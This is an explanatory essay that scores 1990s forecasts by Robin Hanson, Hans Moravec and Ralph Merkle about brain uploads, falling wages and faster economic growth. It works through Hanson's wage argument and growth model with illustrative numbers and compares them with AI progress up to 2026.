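# Scoring 1990s economic forecasts of brain uploads, falling wages and faster growth

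## What was forecast in the 1990s and how to score it

An upload, also called a brain emulation, is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. In the 1990s a few writers treated uploads, and human-level machine intelligence more generally, as a problem in economics. They asked what would happen to wages, and how fast the world economy would grow, if a factory could make workers. Some of their forecasts have dates, some hold only if a particular event happens first, and others come from curves they fitted to very long runs of economic history.

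### The writers and where they published

Robin Hanson wrote most of these forecasts. According to his biographical page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he has a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology and master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and he worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. In 1998 he was a health policy scholar at Berkeley, and he later became an economics professor at George Mason University. He had promoted betting markets on scientific questions since 1988, so it is a little surprising that his own growth forecasts seldom include probabilities.

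Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated when computers would match the brain in raw power. Ralph Merkle wrote a report for Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center on how soon microscopes and computers could trace the wiring of a whole brain. That report dates from November 1989, but it belongs with the 1990s forecasts because Hanson relied on it.

All three moved in the same small circle. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* describes the institute's mailing list as perhaps its most important product, and Hanson as one of the list's more thoughtful regulars. The magazine published 17 issues, including two articles each by Moravec and Merkle according to Reboil's *Extropy* page, and had several thousand subscribers according to *The Extropian Creed*. It was a hobbyist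 magazine, but outsiders noticed it. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) ranked Hanson "chief among the thinkers" in *Extropy*.

In March 1998, Bostrom told the list in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998) that a more formal outlet, the *Journal of Transhumanism* (now the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*), had published its first issue, which included a paper by Moravec. The journal also printed comments from readers. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Hanson complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. Moravec agreed that the paper was a popular book chapter and described himself as "better at making up ideas than fighting for them".

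Hanson kept several of his papers on web pages and continued to revise them, so a forecast can exist in more than one version, and the date of the version matters.

### The vocabulary

Making an upload would take three steps: scanning a brain in fine detail; reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan and adding models of how each type of neuron works; and running the whole structure on a powerful computer. The first two steps depend on a *connectome*, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Biologists had one for a nematode worm, with a few hundred neurons, before the 1990s. A connectome is much less than an upload because it does not by itself show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Merkle's forecast in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989) covers only the map, and he stated that the structure would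 still have to be matched to the electrical behavior of the cells.

*Machine labor* is work by machines that can take a human's place in a job, such as a program that clients use instead of an accountant. Such a program is a *substitute*, which replaces human work. A spreadsheet that lets an accountant handle twice as many clients is a tool and a *complement*, which raises the value of human work. The same technology can be a complement at one time and a substitute at another. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives the example of horses, which carriages made more useful and cars later made unnecessary.

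The stronger effect determines what happens to pay through workers' *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of an input. If four bakers make 400 loaves a day and five make 460, the fifth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves. Under competition, a baker's daily wage will settle near the value of those 60 loaves, even though the average baker makes 92. Adding many more bakers, human or otherwise, to the same ovens lowers the marginal product.

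Wages can fall only as far as the *subsistence wage*, the lowest income on which a worker can keep working. It covers food and shelter for a human, and hardware, power and cooling for an upload. If an upload's expenses came to two dollars an hour, it could keep working for that wage even where a human could not live on it. Much of the argument about uploads depends on this gap between human and upload subsistence wages.

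Wages also differ from the *labor share*, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. A fall in the labor share does not prove that wages fell. If an economy's income doubles from 100 to 200 and workers' total pay rises from 60 to 90, the same workers are 50% better off, even though their share has fallen from 60% to 45%.

*World product* is the total yearly output of the world economy, adjusted for inflation. If the value of output rises from 100 to 107 while prices rise by 3%, world product has grown by a little under 4%. Hanson usually expresses such growth as a *doubling time*, the years an economy needs to double its output at its current growth rate. The conversion is short. Output that grows at a continuous rate g multiplies by e^(gt) over t years, and it has doubled when e^(gt) = 2, so

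doubling time = ln 2 / g = 0.693 / g.

At 3% a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.03, or 23 years. At 4.3% it is 16 years, and at 45% it is about 18 months. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) applies the same conversion to a 3% discount rate.

Dividing 0.693 by the growth rate gives the doubling time only if the rate is continuous. Statistical offices report growth from one year to the next, and the matching continuous rate is ln(1 + r). The difference is trivial for ordinary growth, since 3% from year to year is 2.96% continuous, but it is large for the rates in these forecasts. An economy that grows by 100% in a year doubles in one year, but dividing 0.693 by 1.00 gives eight months. A four-year doubling time means yearly growth of about 19%, and a one-month doubling time means an economy some 4,000 times larger after twelve months.

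A *growth mode* is a long period of roughly constant exponential growth. In Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, first written in 1998, the modes are hunting, farming and industry. Hanson estimated in the May 2000 version that world product doubled about every 900 years under farming. He used this history to ask when the next mode might begin.

### The claims

Nine claims are definite enough to check. Moravec's claims measure computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) puts the brain's equivalent at 100 million MIPS. The wage argument comes from *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994). In 1998, Hanson posted a short forecast of faster growth to the mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and later that year announced a formal model of machine labor there, in *Economic Growth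 Assuming Machine Intelligence*.

| Source | Written | Claim | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | November 1989 | A complete map of the human brain's cellular connections | "Only a few decades away" | Imaging and computing keep improving |
| Hanson, upload essay | March 1994 | The number of uploads explodes, wages fall, total wealth rises | No date | Uploads come before human-level AI, and copying is legal and cheap |
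| Moravec, hardware paper | December 1997 | Machines with the brain's computing power cost about $1,000 | The 2020s | Computing keeps getting cheaper at the pace of the 1990s |
| Moravec, reply to Hanson | March 1998 | AI with full human performance | Year 20 of a simple model, so about 2017 | The cost of computing halves every year, and 100 million MIPS is enough |
| Hanson, paper on investment | April 1998 | The economy enters a mode of very fast growth | Near 2150 | The long rise in the savings rate continues |
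| Hanson, list post | June 1998 | A growth mode with a doubling time between one month and four years | "Within the next 50 years or so" | History is a guide |
| Hanson, growth model | September 1998 | Growth rises tenfold or more; wages could fall as fast as computer prices | No date | Machines can substitute for human labor |
| Hanson, later text of the model | After September 1998 | World product doubles every one to two years | Median date around 2025 | Historical growth trends continue |
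| Hanson, revised growth modes | May 2000 | A doubling time of weeks | Within a century | The next mode resembles earlier ones |

The date of the 2025 claim is slightly uncertain because the surviving text of the growth model is undated. The text is probably later than the announcement, because in it Hanson thanks Doug Bailey, whose comments he answered on the list on 5 October 1998 in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*.

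The 1994 essay is the easiest of these to misread because it names no year for uploads. Hanson writes of what might "someday" happen, calls the scenario "rather likely", and addresses his practical advice to readers who expect that they, or people they care about, might live to see it. The essay therefore shouldn't be marked wrong on the grounds that a date has passed. Hanson did mention 2025 a few years later, as the middle of a projection of economic growth and as a favorite date among people who thought hardware was the only obstacle to machine intelligence. A careless reader could combine the two texts into a forecast of uploads by 2025, which Hanson made in neither.

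Hanson gave three dates for fast growth. In April 1998 he put it near 2150, in June within about fifty years, and in the later text of the model around 2025. The April date comes from extending a trend in savings, and the other two from extending the sequence of growth modes. All three have to count, because otherwise an admirer or a critic could pick whichever date suited them.

### Rules for scoring

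A dated claim is right, wrong or not yet due. A claim that something will happen by 2048 can be scored right as soon as it happens, but it can't be scored wrong until 2048 has passed. Scorers need to fix the meaning of vague wording before they check the outcome. "A few decades" from 1989 most naturally means three or four, which gives 2019 to 2029. "The 2020s" end in December 2029. Hanson often hedges with "may" and "could". Strictly speaking, a claim that something may happen is never wrong, so it is more useful to score the event he described and treat the hedge as a sign of low confidence.

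A *conditional forecast* is a claim about what will follow if some event happens, not about whether or when the event will happen. While a dam holds, a dry village is not evidence for or against the claim "If the dam breaks, the village will flood." (Under one convention in formal logic, an "if" statement with a false premise counts as true. That convention doesn't help with scoring, because it would count every conditional forecast about an event that never happened as correct.) So the premise and the logic need separate tests. For the 1994 essay, one test is whether uploads have arrived, and whether they arrived before human-level AI. The other is whether falling wages would follow if uploads did arrive. Economists can examine that before any uploads exist, by checking the steps of the argument and looking at cases where something like the premise has held.

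Claims based on models need a third scoring method, because a model's final prediction may be decades away but its inputs can be checked now. Hanson assumed in his growth model, among other things, that computer prices halve every two years and that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and we can compare both rates with what happened. We can also check the model's intermediate predictions, such as that wages rise along with output per person for as long as machines do only a few jobs. These checks can't settle whether the final prediction is correct, since a model can be wrong despite good inputs or reach the right answer by luck.

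Forecasters who state probabilities usually face a stricter test, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Calculating the score requires a numerical probability, which writers in the 1990s seldom gave. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, gives the argument from growth trends "substantial credence" along with "a lot of uncertainty". If the event failed to occur, the score would be 0.09 if that phrase meant 30% and 0.49 if it meant 70%, so the result would depend almost entirely on the scorer's guess.

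The median date of 2025 comes closest to a forecast with a probability, since a median implies a 50% chance on either side. But a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so the score can't show whether the forecaster had any skill. Brier scores are informative when averaged over many forecasts, and there are few here.

Scorers can nearly always compare a forecast with a simple baseline, the forecast that nothing will change. For an event that has never occurred, such as the first upload, the baseline is that it still will not have occurred. For something already growing, the baseline is growth at the same rate. In 1998, that meant a world economy that kept doubling about every 15 years, the figure Hanson gave for the current growth mode. Without this comparison, easy forecasts look impressive. Anyone could have predicted in 1998 that computers would get cheaper, so forecasters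 should get credit only if they came closer to the actual price than an extension of the old trend would have.

A numerical forecast can be scored against a no-change forecast by dividing its error by the no-change forecast's error and subtracting the result from one. If a forecaster predicts growth of 6%, the old rate was 4%, and the true figure is 5.5%, the errors are 0.5 and 1.5 points and the score is 0.67. A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the no-change forecast scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

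Comparing forecasts with a prediction of "no change" favors caution when the subject is a rare upheaval. Someone who predicted every year since the invention of farming that the economy would grow about as fast next year as it had this year would have been right nearly every time, but would have given no warning of the industrial revolution. A forecaster who loses to "no change" over a few decades may have been wrong about the date or about the mechanism, which are different errors.

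## The argument that copied minds would drive down wages

Hanson's 1994 essay begins with his suspicion, after nine years in AI research, that designing a mind from scratch might be among the hardest design tasks people would ever face. Computers would get faster regardless, so the world might have hardware as powerful as a brain long before anyone knew what program to run on it. Uploading might be easier because it would copy an existing mind instead of designing a new one. Hanson compares it to porting software, which means moving it to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding it if she knows the language it was written in. Engineers might likewise copy a brain without understanding how its parts produce thought, once they knew how each small unit (a synapse, say, or a cluster of cells) responds to its neighbors.

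Until that happens, workers do well. Computers that lack human-level intelligence mostly complement human labor, so people's ability to work remains the largest part of the world's wealth. High wages also make the first upload worth paying for. In July 2000 Hanson told the Extropy Institute's mailing list that somebody would probably make a single upload for less than $1 billion, because of the vast sums it could earn.

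Once the first upload exists, its cost matters much less, because anyone with the file and a second computer has a second worker, who needs no childhood or professional training. Hanson grants that income per person has risen for several centuries while the human population grew, because capital and knowledge grew faster. But uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build their hardware and lenders could finance it, and he expected their numbers to grow faster than total wealth.

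A few capable people who agreed to be copied over and over for low pay could fill every job in a trade, even if most people refused. Wages in each trade would then fall, for humans as well as uploads, to about the lowest level that any capable upload accepts, while total wealth rose. Hanson adds that over many rounds of copying, selection would favor uploads who value life even when it is hard. *Racing toward the spike* (Broderick, 2004) quotes him as seeing "very little chance" that cheap copying would leave the typical copy with an income much above subsistence.

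### The contract lawyer, with numbers

The essay's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Hanson gives no figures for her, so the ones here are invented.

Suppose 10,000 human contract lawyers each earn $100,000 a year. The computer and body for an upload cost $50,000 and last ten years. Power, cooling and repairs cost $8,000 a year, and one of the lawyers believes a copy of herself would find life worth living with another $2,000 a year to spend. If someone else paid for the hardware, she would agree to be copied as long as the copy could earn more than $10,000 a year.

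Nobody has to give it the hardware, because the copy can start life in debt. A lender who puts up $50,000 at 10% interest over ten years collects

50,000 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−10) = $8,137 a year,

which raises the copy's minimum wage to about $18,100. At the going rate of $100,000 it could repay the loan, cover its costs and still have over $80,000 more than it needs. So the lawyer agrees to another copy, and then another, until the wage reaches $18,100.

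The number of copies needed depends on demand. If the wage halves each time the number of lawyers quadruples, there will be about 304,000 lawyers when copying stops, roughly thirty times the original 10,000. Few of the original lawyers would stay for $18,100, so nearly all of the 304,000 would be copies of one woman. The lawyers' total pay would have risen from $1 billion to $5.5 billion.

If a second, equally capable upload wants only $500 a year beyond her costs, her copies will work for about $16,600 and displace the first woman's copies. The capable upload who will accept the least sets the wage. Hanson mentions an exception in a footnote, where the group of willing uploads is small enough to conspire to keep wages up.

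Cheaper hardware would change the final wage a great deal, while a different assumption about demand would change only the number of copies. On the mailing list in 2000, Hanson compared a human at $50,000 a year with an upload at $500. In a 2006 debate with the bioethicist James Hughes, he used $1 a year for the upload. Both numbers were illustrations, not estimates of what an upload would cost. He told Hughes that his argument required uploads to be much cheaper than people, but not more capable.

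Total wealth rises in the example because clients get far more legal work and lenders earn interest. A human lawyer who owns only her skills is still worse off. To replace a $100,000 salary at 10% interest, she would need to own $1 million of the loans. The essay's claim that most people gain therefore holds only if they already own a range of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and if enough of the copies' wages go toward repayment. To help people who lose out, Hanson preferred taxing uploads to banning them. He admitted that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

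### The objection that uploads also spend

In July 2000 Billy Brown, a list member posting as bbrown (2000), objected in *Upload Economics* that Hanson had examined only the supply of labor. Brown argued that uploads would also spend their wages, and that this would offset some of the downward pressure on pay. He had already compared copying to ordinary population growth, only faster. Hanson replied that the speed "is what makes all the difference". When Brown pressed the point the next day, Hanson referred him to the 1998 growth model and said that fully including the added demand gives "the same result".

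Hanson didn't explain why in that message, but the lawyer example shows one reason. Suppose the copies' spending doubles the number of lawyers that clients want at every wage. There would then be about 608,000 lawyers, each still earning $18,100. When factories can make more of a product at constant cost, extra demand raises output but not the price. Human workers would gain from the copies' spending only where the copies bought something that uploads couldn't supply.

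This reply depends on the cost of hardware staying constant. If chips or electricity ran short, extra demand would push up the price of hardware and raise the lowest wage a copy could accept, and much of the gain would go to whoever owned the chips. Brown had also asked, in an earlier message in December 1999, whether an economy made up mostly of services and information could grow as fast as uploads reproduce. If it could, wages might stay well above the minimum as long as demand exceeded what the factories could supply. So the objection affects how fast wages fall, and perhaps how far, but it doesn't remove the reason for them to fall.

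Brown doubted that copying would be cheap. He imagined a multi-million-dollar job that would take a team of specialists weeks. Hanson answered that scanning a brain would take a lot of work but copying the resulting software would not. Hanson's argument is stronger, since copying software was trivial in 2000 and still is, even for the largest AI models.

Other members of the list asked who would benefit. One, posting as xgl, argued that if each new mind produces more than it consumes, people must become richer on average, so falling wages would be "at best a phase". Hanson agreed that total wealth would rise, but an average can rise while people who have only their labor to sell lose. Hal Finney, another member, thought that each upload who made copies would harm the rest by pushing down their pay. Hanson replied that customers gain whatever a competitor loses in this way, and that some redistribution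 would leave "every creature" better off. This is standard economics, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that a government would carry out the redistribution. Hughes pressed him on this point in 2006 and called for minimum wages and limits on copying. Hanson answered that any law that raised upload wages a lot would keep most uploads from existing, and that he could hardly imagine regulators raising them more than tenfold.

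### AI came first

The wage argument holds only if cheap uploads appear while human labor is still valuable. Hanson stated this condition on the list as "before strong AI". In 1994 he had called the scenario "rather likely" and put an "if" in the title. By July 2000 he had dropped the "if" and wrote that sentient AI seemed "very unlikely" to come before uploads, "being a vastly harder problem".

When asked for his reasons, he cited his years in the field and offered an analogy with animals. He said animal intelligence is already cheap and comes with a body, yet very few organizations replace much human labor with it. Brown answered that people can train computers far better than they can train animals. His passing remark has held up better than the analogy, since developers produced the AI systems that now do skilled work by training them.

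Hanson held to his view for years. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to invent general AI through a few key insights. Another post on the blog estimated that, at past rates of progress, ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. In *The Age of Em*, his later book about uploads, he said it had at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future. He later put that chance at 80%.

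By December 2026 nobody had uploaded a human mind, but AI could do a good deal of professional work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason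 Furman (2026), who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, judges that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 people did under him.

These systems still fall short of people at some kinds of work. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

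Hanson's forecast that uploads would arrive before human-level AI should count as a miss. It could still come true, because no AI yet matches people at everything, but AI would have to stall for a long time. Hanson thought in 2000 that scientists would need another thirty to fifty years, until 2030 to 2050, to learn enough about how the brain works. His 1994 claim that wages would fall if uploads came first is untested.

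### Models trained on human text

Hanson considered two ways to get a human-level mind into a machine, writing one or copying one from a brain. Large language models, the kind of program behind most current AI, don't fit either description well. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting text, most of it written by people. Nobody writes the model's skills line by line or fully understands how they work. In 1994 Hanson expected that people could create a human-level mind without fully understanding it only if they copied a brain.

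In this respect the models resemble uploads more than they resemble the hand-designed AI of the essay. But they are built from what millions of people wrote, and contain no model of any one person's neurons. It seems reasonable to call this a third route. Hanson gets no credit on timing for it, because it needed neither brain scanners nor models of cells.

Some of Hanson's readers had already questioned the distinction between the first two routes. In a critique of *The Age of Em*, Econlib (2016) argued that uploads and general AIs would differ only modestly in practice, because employers would choose robot-like humans to copy. A commenter on Hanson's blog thought his exact mechanism unlikely but kept returning to its economics when imagining "abundant LLMs" (large language models). Neither describes training on text as a separate route, a description that follows from how engineers build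 the models.

### Which conclusions need a brain

The wage argument is simpler for trained AI models than for uploads. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has hardware for. The developer doesn't need to find a volunteer who would accept a low income, because a model doesn't require any income. In the lawyer example, this removes the $2,000 of spending money, so the lowest possible wage is the cost of hardware and power, about $16,100.

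However, a mind that is cheap to copy may still be expensive to run. In TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026), Hanke argues that AI costs more than hiring humans. If a year of machine legal work cost $120,000 to run, a lawyer earning $100,000 would keep her job even if the developer could copy the software for free. This example follows Hanson's own reasoning but assumes a higher running cost, which could fall as hardware gets cheaper.

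Hanson expected training uploads to be like the software business, with a large upfront cost and a price well above the cost of one more copy. He thought some families of uploads would control their numbers centrally to protect that price. In 2000 he added that the first company's intellectual property would keep wages above the cost of hardware and energy until competitors found substitutes. AI developers are in much the same position. They pay for training up front, recover the money by charging for use, and lose pricing power when a rival offers something as good.

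He also thought that having thousands of identical workers would help in contract law, because a client who had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the others. In creative trades, the lack of variety would be a handicap. Both points apply to a language model that serves millions of people, and any flaw in one copy of the model is also in all the others.

Hanson's reason for expecting a sudden change doesn't apply to AI. An upload that works at all is a complete worker, so he could write of a particular day when the money would start to flow. AI has improved one ability at a time, and a system that does half of a job may raise the value of the person who does the other half. METR warns against reading its time horizons as a measure of whole jobs, partly because its tasks suit a newcomer with little background, while real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.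 Hanson had noticed a similar obstacle for uploads, who would learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Consistent with that, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, the AI company's head of economics, had seen no significant effect of AI on American employment by the summer of 2026.

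The money also goes to different people. An upload earns a wage, pays its debts and keeps what is left. Hanson could say that poor copies had preferred existing to not existing. When the worker is an AI model, everything clients pay above the running cost goes to the firms that own the model and the hardware, so who owns shares in those firms matters even more than it did in the essay.

### Janitors, programmers and savings

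In a footnote, Hanson wrote that janitors' jobs "should be safer longer than programmer jobs" because early uploads would lack good bodies. He expected uploads to start in trades that need only crude eyes and fingers, such as writing novels and doing mathematics.

The footnote was right about which work machines would learn first. METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and Furman's example is an office full of economists. Hanson gave only part of the reason, though. Newsroom America describes coding and mathematics as areas where a computer can check the answer, which makes it easier to train a model by rewarding success. Hanson didn't anticipate this in the essay. The word "safer" also refers to jobs, and a machine's ability to write code doesn't by itself show that programmers have lost theirs. The footnote therefore gets full marks for the order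 of abilities but none yet for employment.

The essay ends by advising readers to diversify their assets so that a large fall in wages would hurt them less. It suggests buying mutual funds and real estate, and perhaps finding ways to sell a fraction of their future wages. Those who can't diversify are advised to save more. Another footnote gives the same advice for a world in which AI comes before uploads.

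The advice is better judged as insurance than as a forecast, since a homeowner whose house hasn't burned down was not wrong to buy a policy. It may be sound even if wages never fall. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok 2026) discusses an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which AI makes the economy 32.4% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise have been and cuts the labor share from 60% to 45.2%. Total labor income is almost exactly the same as without AI. By the same arithmetic, capital income rises about 80%, from 40 to about 73 for every 100 of output in the economy without AI, and a worker with no investments would receive none of that increase.

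## A growth model with machine labor

The upload essay deals with one trade at a time. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson put the same idea into a standard growth model to work out how cheap machine workers would affect wages and growth across a whole economy. The equations apply equally to uploads and AI programs. The paper's 2025 date does not come from the equations.

Hanson changed the paper soon after he announced it. The abstract he posted on 30 September 1998 covers machines that substitute for human labor, and the only wage change it mentions is a fall. On *The Economics of Science Fiction*, a web page listing his papers, Hanson dates the retitled version to October 1998 and gives a new abstract, in which wages first rise with computer productivity and then fall.

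### The production function

Hanson starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a formula that economists often use to link an economy's output to its inputs:

Y = A L^a K^b M^c

Y is output, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, from roads to people's education, and A is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If a is 0.25, for example, 1% more labor yields about 0.25% more output. Under competition, a worker's wage equals the marginal product of labor, aY/L, which is a fixed fraction of output per worker.

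His main addition is to split labor into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines that can each do one human's work. The machines in U substitute for people, while the computers in M complement them. Both have the same price, P, which falls steadily relative to other prices.

In Hanson's example, a is 0.25, b is 0.5 and c is 0.02. The 0.25 looks low because the model counts education and training as capital, so a "wage" is pay for raw labor, without the return on schooling. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input multiplies output by only 1.7, as if some further input, such as land, were in fixed supply. Hanson chose exponents that add up to less than 1 so that growth could settle at a steady rate, and this choice greatly affects the results.

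### When a machine worker is worth buying

The owner of a computer has two yearly costs: interest on the purchase price, and the loss in value as newer computers get cheaper. If the interest rate is i and computer prices fall at the rate p, a machine worker pays for itself once

human wage ≥ (i + p) × P.

Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, so p is 0.693 / 2, or 34.7% a year. Suppose interest is 10% and a human worker earns $45,000 a year (both numbers are invented). A firm would then pay up to 45,000 / (0.10 + 0.347), or about $100,000, for a machine that does the same work. If computer prices were steady, it would pay up to $450,000. Firms will pay much less when prices are falling rapidly because they can get a better deal by waiting.

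Until the price drops that far, nobody buys machine workers and the wage is aY/H. Wages therefore rise exactly as fast as output per head. In Hanson's example that is 2.8% a year, enough to double wages every 25 years. Anyone can compare this with wage records, but a Cobb-Douglas model without machine workers has the same implication, so a good match would be weak evidence for the rest of the paper.

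### From 4.3% growth to 45%

The growth of output is the growth of technology plus the growth of each input, weighted by its exponent. Call the growth of output g, of general technology t, and of the human population h. Investors add ordinary capital until its return equals the interest rate, and when that rate is constant, ordinary capital grows as fast as output, at g. They add computers faster, at g + p, because computers keep getting cheaper. Before the switch to machine workers, labor grows only with the population, so

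g = t + a h + b g + c (g + p),

which rearranges to

g = (t + a h + c p) / (1 − b − c).

Hanson sets technology growth at 1% a year and population growth at 1.5%. The numerator is then 1% + 0.375% + 0.69%, or 2.07%. Dividing by 0.48 gives growth of 4.3% a year, a doubling time of 16 years.

After the switch, investors buy machine workers on the same terms as other computers, so the total supply of labor also grows at g + p. The equation becomes

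g = t + b g + (a + c)(g + p),

or

g = (t + (a + c) p) / (1 − a − b − c).

The numerator is now 1% + 0.27 × 34.7%, or 10.4%, and the denominator is 0.23. So growth is 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

Two changes produce this tenfold jump. The numerator is five times as large, because improvements in computers now apply to all labor, not just to a small sector with an exponent of 0.02. The denominator is about half as large, because the slow growth of the human population no longer limits output.

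The second change requires an enormous number of machines. Total labor grows at 80% a year, doubling about every ten months. Joe Jenkins, a member of the Extropy Institute's mailing list, doubted that the supply of machine minds could keep up with demand, because minds might object to seeing thousands of copies of themselves. Hanson answered that there might well be political intervention, but that the first step was to see what would happen without it.

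### Why wages fall with computer prices

Once machine workers can be bought, competition pushes the human wage down to the cost of a machine, (i + p) × P, as it did for the contract lawyers. If i and p stay constant, the wage is proportional to the computer price, so both halve every two years. The worker's $45,000 wage would fall to $22,500 after two years and about $1,400 after ten.

As in the upload essay, humans could still grow rich from what they own. If they kept a constant fraction of all capital, including the machine workers or the debts those workers owed, income per person would rise by more than 40% a year. When another list member, Mike Lorrey, read the paper as predicting general poverty, Hanson replied that his results were consistent with humans consuming everything or with humans consuming no more per head than the machines.

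The fall in wages also depends on customers not caring who does the work. Hanson considers the possibility that people will pay for some services only if a human performs them, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. If such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05 out of the original 0.25, growth is 31% instead of 45% and the doubling time is 27 months instead of 18. Wages, however, rise with output per head, at about 30% a year. Workers' share drops to a fifth of what it was, but at that rate output per head grows fivefold in under six years and makes up the loss. The forecast of fast growth is therefore much less sensitive to whether some jobs stay human than the forecast of falling wages is.

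### Machines that take over one job type at a time

In the simple version, machines become worth buying for every human job at the same time. Hanson calls this unrealistic and builds a second version with a continuum of job types, ranked by how much better humans are at them than computers. Machines do the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, humans do the rest, and machines take over more jobs as computers get cheaper.

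Call the fraction of job types that machines do x, and the human advantage at the border R. If R is 3, one person does as much work there as three computers. Two things are then true of the human wage:

- It is R times what a computer earns.
- It is proportional to (1 − x) times output per head.

The second relation explains why wages rise at first. While machines do few jobs, output per head grows faster than 1 − x shrinks. If machines' share of job types rises from 10% to 20%, for example, wages still rise as long as output per head grows by more than 12.5% in the meantime. The first relation explains the later fall. A computer's earnings halve every two years, so human wages can rise only while R doubles in less than two years. Hanson points out that if there is a ceiling on how much better humans are than computers at any job, R eventually stops rising and wages fall almost as fast as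 computer prices, but if there is no ceiling and R climbs fast enough, wages can keep rising forever.

Hanson also uses this version to estimate how quickly the border could move. If humans' advantage is three times as large at the 75th-percentile job as at the 25th, then as machines go from 25% to 75% of job types, R triples and 1 − x falls to a third of its value, so R / (1 − x) rises ninefold. Together, the two relations imply that this ratio's growth rate is p plus the growth rate of output per head. Hanson assumes that output per head grows 22% a year, and adding 34.7% for p gives 56.7% a year. At that rate, a ninefold rise takes ln 9 / 0.567, or 3.9 years, which he rounds to four.

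Hanson doesn't say what happens to pay in those four years, but his numbers imply that the human wage ends up about 22% lower, because output per head more than doubles while 1 − x falls to a third. If the advantage at the 75th percentile is thirty times as large instead of three, the same transition takes about eight years and wages nearly double. Whether workers gain or lose during the transition therefore depends on this factor, which nobody had measured. Hanson uses three only as an illustration and offers no evidence for it.

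A third version separates computer hardware from software and raw labor from training. Wages and growth behave much as before.

### Changing the assumptions

The assumption about computer prices does most of the work. The equations above give these results for slower declines, with everything else as in Hanson's example:

| Computer prices halve every | Growth before machine labor | Growth after | Doubling time after | Wages after |
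|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | 1.5 years | Halve every 2 years |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% | 2.8 years | Halve every 4 years |
| 8 years | 3.2% | 15% | 4.8 years | Halve every 8 years |
| Never | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years | Flat |

If the price of machine labor falls only half as fast, growth still rises sevenfold. If the price doesn't fall at all, growth rises by only 50%, to about the rate Hanson took as normal for the world in 1998. The explosive growth in his example therefore depends on machine labor getting cheaper every year.

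The last row also depends on the exponents adding up to 0.77. The growth equation divides by the gap between their sum and one, so a smaller gap means faster growth after the switch. When Hanson raises all three exponents by a fifth, the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.08 and the doubling time drops below six months. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models of full automation, Trammell and Korinek (2023) treat the gap as the share of income that goes to land and other natural resources, which they put below 5%. At 5%, the multiplier on technology growth rises from about 1.5 to 20 once machines can do all work, even if computers have no special price trend. Hanson could fairly call his sum of 0.77 conservative.

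Hanson was also cautious about technology, which in his main examples improves at the same pace regardless of the economy's size. Doug Bailey asked on the mailing list why he hadn't let growth feed back into technology. Hanson said he wanted to avoid being accused of having "cooked" the speedup. The paper includes one example of feedback, in which industries learn by producing. In that example, lowering human labor's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth becomes impossible. Results that change this much when the exponent falls by 0.01 are of little use for forecasting, so he was right to rely on the model without feedback.

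Hanson ignores depreciation, but it matters little. If computers wear out at a constant rate, owners need to earn more from each one, but the growth rates in the equations don't change. In the example with the $45,000 worker, 20% yearly wear lowers the price a firm will pay for a computer from about $100,000 to $70,000. Computer prices fall that much in about a year, so the switch comes about a year later.

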